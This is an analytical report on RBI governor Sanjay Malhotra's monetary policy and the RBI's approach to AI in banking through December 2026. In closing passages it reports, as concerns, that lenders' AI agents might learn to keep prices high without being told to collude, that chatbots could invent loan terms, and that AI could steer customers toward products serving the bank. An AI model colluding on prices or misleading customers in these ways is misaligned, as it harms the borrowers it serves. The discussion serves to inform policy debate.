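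On 4 December 2026 the MPC raised the repo rate by 50 basis points. About 90% of the 61 economists in a Reuters poll had expected 25, according to VCCircle's *RBI surprises with outsized 50-basis-point rate hike as inflation risks grow* (2026). The last increase of that size was in September 2022, when inflation was 7.4%. Hindustan Times' *RBI's rationally hawkish action* (2026) defended the decision and said almost all independent experts had expected it. They had expected an increase, but not one of that size. Mazumdar, an economist at the state-owned Bank of Baroda, also thought the decision was right and expected the repo rate to peak at 6.5%.

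The prediction that Malhotra would be an obedient governor looks weaker after these two increases. The 2025 cuts gave ministers what they had asked for, but inflation was low enough to justify most of them, and economists from outside the RBI voted the same way. A rise of 50 basis points makes government borrowing more expensive, and it was larger than almost anyone had forecast. Still, raising rates was easier with the economy growing at 7.9%. A harder test would be the conditions when the government appointed him, with growth of 5.4% and inflation above 6%, but inflation was already falling by his first meeting.

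### Inflation and growth, then and now

| Measure | At the appointment | In early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, latest month | 6.21% (October 2024) | 6.09% (October 2026) |
| Growth, latest quarter | 5.4% (July to September 2024) | 7.9% (July to September 2026) |
| Repo rate | 6.50% | 6.00% |
| Repo rate less inflation | 0.29% | −0.09% |

Inflation is almost back where it started, growth is much faster, and the real interest rate is slightly lower. The real rate was −0.59% just before the December increase, which helps to explain why the committee raised the policy rate by 50 basis points. The real rate depends on which measure of inflation is used, and against core inflation of 4.5% it is now 1.5%.

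The figures within each column are not strictly comparable over time, because the statistics ministry has changed both series. It first raised its growth figure for July to September 2024 from 5.4% to 5.6%. In February 2026 it introduced a new growth series, with 2022-23 as the base year, and a new price index based on spending patterns in 2023-24. Food makes up about 37% of the new index, down from 46%, so the same jump in food prices now adds less to inflation. The new method therefore did not create the rise in inflation in late 2026, which would probably have been bigger under the old index.

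The law defines failure as average inflation outside the 2% to 6% band for three quarters in a row. The RBI then has to send the government a report that explains the causes, proposes remedies and estimates when inflation will return to target. The RBI pays no fine, the governor does not lose his job, and the RBI need not publish the report. It sent one in November 2022, after inflation had averaged more than 6% for three quarters in a row, and kept it confidential.

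Inflation first passed 6% in October, so October to December 2026 is the earliest quarter that can count. The RBI expects 6.3% for that quarter. In October it forecast 5.7% for January to March, and Mazumdar noted that it had since added 0.4 points, raising the forecast to 6.1%. Malhotra said inflation would also be above or close to 6% in April to June 2027. A few tenths of a point in that quarter could therefore decide the legal question, and the answer would come in July, five months before his term ends. The December rate increase can have only a limited effect by then because interest rates work slowly.

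### Bank rules and the rupee

Malhotra's first policy statement, in February 2025, promised to weigh the costs of each regulation against its benefits. The RBI has since made several rules lighter or given banks more time:

- In May 2024, under Das, it had proposed that banks set aside up to 5% of their loans to projects under construction. The final rule of June 2025 requires about 1%.
- It softened a planned requirement for banks to hold more easily sold assets against online deposits, and postponed it by a year to April 2026.
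- In November 2025 it replaced more than 9,000 circulars with 244 consolidated directions.

In October 2025, however, the RBI proposed a stricter rule, under which banks would make provision for losses they expect on loans instead of waiting for borrowers to miss payments. Banks would have until 2031 to absorb the full cost.

The lighter rules made lending cheaper and simpler when the RBI wanted more of it. Bank credit is now growing at more than 19% a year, and in December Malhotra listed rapid credit growth among the risks to inflation. It's hard to tell how much of that growth comes from the lighter rules, since interest rates fell over the same period.

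Malhotra has let the rupee move more than Das did in his last years as governor. A dollar cost just under 85 rupees when Malhotra took over and about 95 in October 2026, so the currency lost roughly a tenth of its value. A weaker rupee helps exporters but makes imported oil more expensive. By December the rupee was rising again. Malhotra said the RBI would curb excessive volatility and otherwise let the exchange rate adjust to economic conditions, according to Pereira (2026), in *RBI hits back at inflation with 50 bps rate hike*. The RBI also made it easier for foreign investors and Indians abroad to buy Indian company bonds, which should bring in more foreign currency.

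### Communication with markets

Bond traders have complained about Malhotra's messages since he took office. Bond prices slipped after his first statement in February 2025, despite the rate cut, because traders had hoped for new measures to put cash into the banking system. In June the MPC surprised them by cutting the rate by twice the expected amount while moving its stance from accommodative back to neutral. Malhotra also said there was very little room left to support growth. Many traders concluded that the cuts were over, but the committee cut again six months later.

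The reaction in December 2026 was sharper. Malhotra said that the "quantum and duration of the tightening cycle is unknown at this juncture" and would depend on incoming data. The yield on ten-year government bonds, which rises when their price falls, jumped to 7.39% within seconds, according to Natti (2026), in *RBI Governor Malhotra's 29-word cue for markets and masses*. A year earlier it had been about 6.5%. Traders had hoped for a large increase followed by a hint that the repo rate would peak at around 6.25%. Without an indication of the peak, they had little basis for pricing long-term bonds, and Natti blames the wording more than the increase itself. But the unexpected size of the increase and the higher inflation forecasts were announced in the same speech, and either could have pushed yields up.

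There is a good case for what Malhotra said, because where the repo rate peaks depends partly on oil and the weather. If he had named 6.25% and then raised the rate above it, traders would have had more reason to complain. He has also been quite precise about the direction of policy. In April 2025 he explained that an accommodative stance meant the committee was considering only a cut or a pause, and in October 2026 he gave the equivalent explanation for calibrated tightening. Natti compared his recent statements and found that in October he tied further increases to signs that inflation was spreading. By December he described inflation as broad-based, so a trader who had applied his October test could have predicted the increase, but not its size of 50 basis points.

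## Statements and policy on artificial intelligence in banking, 2024 to 2026

The RBI's main project on artificial intelligence (AI) began before Malhotra, a computer science graduate, became governor. The bank announced a committee on the subject on 6 December 2024, the day of Das's last interest rate decision, and set it up on 26 December, 15 days into Malhotra's term, according to the RBI's *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework* (2025). The committee's task was to write a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence, or FREE-AI, and the RBI published the committee's report on 13 August 2025. The RBI's response to the report has fallen entirely within Malhotra's term.

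### The FREE-AI report

Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a professor of computer science at IIT Bombay, chaired the committee. The other seven members came from IIT Madras, government bodies, a law firm, HDFC Bank, Microsoft's Indian research arm and the RBI itself. No member came from a consumer organisation, and the outside meetings listed in the committee's report (RBI, 2025) were mostly with banks, technology companies and consultants.

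The committee proposed seven principles, which it called sutras. AI should be trustworthy, understandable, safe and energy-efficient, and it should put people first and treat customers fairly. Institutions should be accountable for the results of the AI systems they use, however independently those systems work. Under the remaining principle, "Innovation over Restraint", responsible innovation takes priority over caution when all else is equal. Because all else is seldom equal, this principle gives a bank little help in choosing between a powerful model and a safer one.

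Half of the committee's 26 recommendations promote AI and half control it. To promote AI, the committee suggested shared data and computing power, models built for Indian finance and languages, and an initial fund of 50 billion rupees, with perhaps 10 billion more a year for five years. To control it, the committee suggested that banks adopt a board-level AI policy, list and audit every AI system they use, report incidents, and tell customers when they are dealing with AI.

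The liability proposal is the most debatable. A bank would still compensate customers for their losses, but supervisors would treat a first mistake leniently if the bank had followed proper safety procedures. Some tolerance is reasonable because banks that fear punishment tend to hide their failures, but a lending model can repeat one mistake thousands of times before anybody notices.

### From recommendations to rules

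By early December 2026 the RBI had made more progress on controls than on the committee's plans for new institutions and spending.

| Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Board oversight, lists of models, testing, human override | Final guidance of 3 December 2026 |
| Data governance | Draft published in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | New rulebook of November 2026 for payment companies that are not banks |
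| AI innovation sandbox, fund, standing committee on AI | Not among the commitments Malhotra listed in August 2026 |
| Shared fraud detection (not one of the 26 recommendations) | MuleHunter in use; Digital Payments Intelligence Platform still a proposal in August 2026 |

The most important of these is the guidance of 3 December, which covers models of all kinds, including AI, at banks, other lenders and credit bureaus. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reported that institutions remain accountable for models they buy and should test them independently, even if the seller has certified them. A committee of the board should approve high-risk models, and staff should be able to override an AI system or switch it off. The RBI added that further requirements for AI might follow, but gave no timetable.

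The June draft, the RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), is still advisory. It sets out what institutions "should" do, and the RBI's binding directions prevail wherever the two conflict. The draft defines models broadly, so even a spreadsheet counts if a bank uses it to set the interest rate on a loan. The RBI had issued an earlier draft in 2024, according to EconoTimes, and took comments on the new one until 24 July (RBI, 2026).

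The draft on data would require each institution to set up a board-level data committee and keep a single authoritative source for each item of data, the news agency ANI reported in *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026). The narrower November rulebook includes annual system audits and responds to weaknesses that AI can expose, according to Kawale (2026) in *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment firms amid AI vulnerabilities*.

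The committee wanted the innovation sandbox within about a year. The sandbox would give companies computing power and data to build and test models before release. In August 2026 Malhotra promised to keep the RBI's separate regulatory sandbox, which already lets companies try products on real customers under relaxed rules.

### The FIBAC address

Malhotra (2026) made his fullest case for AI in *Winning in the AI Era*, his speech opening the FIBAC conference in Mumbai on 11 August 2026. The business federation FICCI and the Indian Banks' Association organise the conference each year. Malhotra predicted that AI would define this decade of Indian banking as decisively as economic liberalisation defined the 1990s.

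Malhotra gave five reasons for banks to adopt AI. It can assess borrowers who have no credit history, help staff serve more customers, and use voice services in other Indian languages to reach people who struggle with written English or Hindi. It can also lower costs by taking over routine work such as processing documents, and detect fraud that fixed rules miss. He said AI was not mandatory and every bank should make its own plan, but he urged the bankers to ask how they could speed up adoption.

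### How a model could change one loan decision

The argument about credit depends on "alternative data", such as digital payments, tax returns and utility bills. In an example with invented figures, a tailor who has never had a loan asks a bank for 200,000 rupees for a year. If the tailor repays, the bank earns 16,000 rupees after funding costs. If the tailor defaults, the bank loses 120,000. The bank breaks even when the chance of default is about 11.8%.

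| Information the bank has | Estimated chance of default | Expected result for the bank | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit history, so the bank uses the average for first-time borrowers | 15% | Loss of 4,400 rupees | Refuse |
| Two years of digital sales, GST returns and electricity bills | 5% | Profit of 9,200 rupees | Lend |

The tailor is exactly as reliable in both rows. The bank simply knows more in the second.

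The cost of checking an application also matters, especially for small loans. At the same margin, the bank would earn 1,600 rupees on a loan of 20,000 rupees, so a loan officer's visit costing 2,000 rupees would make even a perfectly safe borrower unprofitable. An automated check might cost a few rupees.

The same model could lead the bank to turn down a second tailor on the same street with the same income. Her customers pay in cash, her sales are too small for GST registration, and the electricity bill is in her landlord's name. The model might treat these missing records as a bad sign and put her chance of default at 14%, too high for the bank to lend. A loan officer who visited the shop might have noticed how busy it was.

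Old lending records can cause similar harm. If a bank used to lend only on harsh terms in one district, more borrowers there will have defaulted, and a model trained on those loans will give lower scores to new applicants from the same place. Deleting caste or religion from the data does not solve the problem, because an address or occupation often indicates either one. The mistake is hard to find, since the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

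Malhotra acknowledged this danger, saying that a model trained on past loans could perpetuate bias against certain places, occupations and communities, and that careless use of AI could create new forms of exclusion faster than regulators could respond. He also said that when a bank refuses a small business on an AI system's advice, the business is entitled to know why. The June draft called for fairness checks and for clearer explanations from models that strongly affect customers, but it gave refused borrowers no right to an explanation.

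### Fraud detection and its limits

Malhotra's case for using AI against fraud is strong, within limits. If a bank holds every transfer above 50,000 rupees to a new recipient, a criminal who discovers the rule can send 49,000. A machine-learning model, which finds patterns in past transactions, can combine weaker signs of fraud, such as an unusual hour, a new phone, and a receiving account that empties within minutes of every deposit. MuleHunter looks for accounts that empty this way, which criminals use to move stolen money.

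In the RBI's text, Malhotra says that it is AI that can beat fraud carried out with AI. Outlook Business (2026) quoted a more absolute spoken version, that "AI and AI alone" could help limit such fraud. But simple measures also work, such as delaying the first large payment to a new recipient to give the victim time to reconsider.

Even an accurate fraud-detection model raises many false alarms, because fraud is rare. If 100 payments in a million are fraudulent, and a model catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones, it will stop about 5,000 legitimate payments, and roughly 98% of its alerts will be wrong. People have to review those alerts, so the human oversight that Malhotra asks for carries a substantial running cost.

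### Risks and safeguards

Malhotra named seven risks. The table sets them beside the safeguards he asked for.

| Risk | What could go wrong | What Malhotra asked of banks |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque models | Nobody can explain why the bank refused a loan | Build the capacity to explain decisions that materially affect customers |
| Bias and exclusion | Past discrimination continues | Design for fairness from the first day |
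| Concentration and herding | Many banks share one model and its faults | No separate measure |
| Dependence on vendors | A bank cannot inspect or replace its own system | Contracts with rights to audit and explanation, and an exit plan |
| Data privacy | A bank collects too much or keeps it too long | Treat the data protection law as a minimum |
| Attacks on AI | Criminals corrupt the data or trick a fraud detector | Test systems by attacking them, before and after launch |
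| Loss of human judgement | Staff blame the model | Keep people able to explain, intervene and overrule |

He also asked banks for a complete inventory of their AI systems, including those inside products they buy, and for policies approved by their boards. He said "The model decided" could never be an acceptable answer to a customer, an auditor or the RBI.

Concentration is the hardest of these risks for banks to manage. Each bank may sensibly choose the best model on the market, but if they all choose the same one, a single fault can cut off credit across the country. Trading models that are too similar can also sell the same assets at the same time. The FREE-AI committee pointed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading by programs far simpler than today's helped wipe nearly $1 trillion off share values within minutes. Because no single bank can see how many others depend on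 its supplier, the committee wanted regulators to keep a register of AI use across the financial sector. In August Malhotra said only that the RBI watches herding in trading with particular care.

### Can banks harness AI responsibly?

Malhotra told the conference that the RBI regards AI as "a capability to be responsibly harnessed" as well as a danger to limit. The case for trying it is reasonable, because criminals will use AI whatever banks do, and many small businesses cannot borrow under the present system. But he gave no figures for any of the five benefits. The committee had quoted an EY estimate that generative AI, which produces text and images, could improve Indian banking operations by up to 46%. EY advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the estimate.

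The word "responsibly" is harder to defend, and the best evidence against it comes from the RBI's own survey of 612 institutions between February and May 2025. Only 127 of them, or 21%, were using or developing AI. The RBI report gives the share of those 127 that had each safeguard:

| Safeguard | Share of AI users |
|---|---|
| Checks for bias, during development only | 35% |
| A person involved in decisions | 28% |
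| Monitoring for changes in data or performance | 21% |
| Records that auditors can follow | 18% |
| Tools that show which factors drove a result | 15% |
| Regular audits | 14% |

On these figures, about 19 of the surveyed institutions had tools that could help tell the tailor why the bank had refused her. The results are a year and a half old, and many banks have surely improved since. Most systems were also simple in 2025 and had less need for elaborate controls. Even so, a bank that keeps no records of a model's decisions can hardly take responsibility for them.

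The survey also weakens the claim about inclusion, at least for the near future. Urban co-operative banks serve many small borrowers, but the smallest of them reported using no AI, and fewer than 10% of the mid-sized and larger ones surveyed used it. If only large banks can afford good models, AI may mainly help them compete for the customers they already want.

Timing is another weakness. In July and August 2026, Malhotra was urging banks to adopt AI, but the final guidance on models did not come until December. It would have been safer to finish the guidance first. The RBI's existing requirements on outsourcing, digital lending and cybersecurity did already apply to AI in part, and the draft guidance had been public since June. In the survey of larger institutions, 85% of respondents said they wanted a regulatory framework for AI.

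### From supervision to financial markets

Before he moved to the RBI, Malhotra had urged customs investigators, as revenue secretary, to use AI against smuggling. He opened *Regulation and Supervision* (Malhotra, 2026), a speech to a conference of supervisors on 9 January, by saying that technology in general had revolutionised banking over the years.

He was more specific on 14 July, when he asked the heads of banks to use AI to work more efficiently and extend their services, while strengthening cybersecurity and internal controls (ANI, *RBI Governor Sanjay Malhotra on AI, Cybersecurity in Banking*, 2026). He was speaking at the RBI's half-yearly meeting with state-owned and selected private banks (Mirza, *RBI urges banks to use AI, strengthen cybersecurity*, 2026). He made the same two points at much greater length in the FIBAC address four weeks later.

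At the Kautilya Economic Conclave in New Delhi on 3 October, Malhotra listed five weak points in the global financial system: high debt, stretched asset prices, borrowing by non-bank institutions, private credit, and cyberattacks that use AI (Hindustan Times' *Global debt, AI risks among 5 financial stability threats* (2026)). He warned that the next crisis might begin with a political shock, a cyberattack or a technical failure rather than in a bank, according to Business Today's *‘Next financial crisis may not start in a bank’* (2026).

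AI was also on that list because the boom in AI investment had pushed up share prices. Malhotra said a slowdown in investment or earnings could make them fall sharply (Dey's *AI investment boom supports markets, but slowdown could trigger sharp repricing* (2026)). He thought India might gain if investors moved their money there from expensive AI shares in rich countries, and said he saw no imminent signs of stress (Prokerala's *India well placed amid global AI risks, strong fundamentals offer resilience* (2026)).

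India could plausibly gain from a gradual decline, because it has few large AI companies for investors to flee. A gain is less plausible in a crash, when frightened investors often sell shares in emerging markets as well, to raise cash or cut their risks. Malhotra said only that the effect "may" be positive. On 4 December, in the statement announcing the half-point rate rise, he again warned of AI-related market volatility.

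### The deputy governors

Malhotra's views on AI differ from his colleagues' mainly in emphasis. Several of them spoke about it at length before he did.

M. Rajeshwar Rao was the most cautious. Panda of Business Standard reported that on 16 September 2025 Rao called for responsible and measured adoption of AI and said that excitement about its benefits should not overshadow prudent risk management. T. Rabi Sankar, whom the FREE-AI committee thanked for his vision and insights, was closer to Malhotra's later position. His *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Rabi Sankar, 2025) is about the balance between innovation and financial stability.

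Four months before the FIBAC address, Swaminathan J. covered much of the same ground in *AI in finance* (2026), a university lecture on 11 April about what can change in finance and what never should. According to Informist Media, he warned that shared AI systems could turn the weaknesses of individual institutions into correlated ones, and said that people and institutions must answer for their use of AI. For him, the real question was whether finance would remain "fair, accountable, inclusive, and humane", as quoted in Bizz Buzz's *AI is a double-edged sword in financial sector, says RBI* (2026). Malhotra shared these concerns, but he began with the reasons to adopt AI and pressed banks harder to act.

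In September 2026, RBI Deputy Governor S.C. Murmu encouraged lenders to use AI to spot borrowers in difficulty early, according to Times of Oman's *RBI Deputy Governor urges lenders to use AI, ML* (2026). In November, he told bank directors to pay attention to AI governance, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported in *'तकनीक और जोखिम पर ध्यान दीजिए'* (2026).

The RBI's policy on AI is hard to credit to Malhotra personally. Many of his examples in August, including the use of tax filings and utility payments to judge new borrowers, were already in the committee's report. His own contribution has been to use his authority as governor to support the adoption of AI.

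### Risks missing from the FIBAC address

Malhotra's list of dangers in August omitted some that the committee had described. He did not discuss hallucinations, the false statements that generative AI can present as fact, although a chatbot that invents the terms of a loan could mislead thousands of customers. The June draft does cover hallucinations. He praised systems that help staff to offer "the right product", but did not discuss the risk that AI will steer customers towards products that serve the bank's interests better than their own.

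He also said little about jobs. He spoke of retraining staff and freeing skilled employees for work that needs judgement, but did not mention employees whose work AI might replace entirely.

The most important omission concerns AI agents, which can take a series of actions without a person approving each one. The committee imagined an agent that collects loan offers for a small business, compares them and completes the deal. It also warned that lenders' agents might learn to keep prices high without being told to collude. C.S. Setty, the chairman of State Bank of India, came closer to addressing this problem in November 2026, when he warned that AI errors could cascade through financial institutions. He called for clearly defined permissions, transaction limits, audit trails and human oversight (Business Standard, *AI errors could pose cascading risks to financial institutions*, 2026). Limits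 on permissions and transactions matter most when software can move money without approval. Malhotra's general demand for human oversight applies to agents too, but a person who reviews a payment after an agent has sent it may be too late to recover the money.
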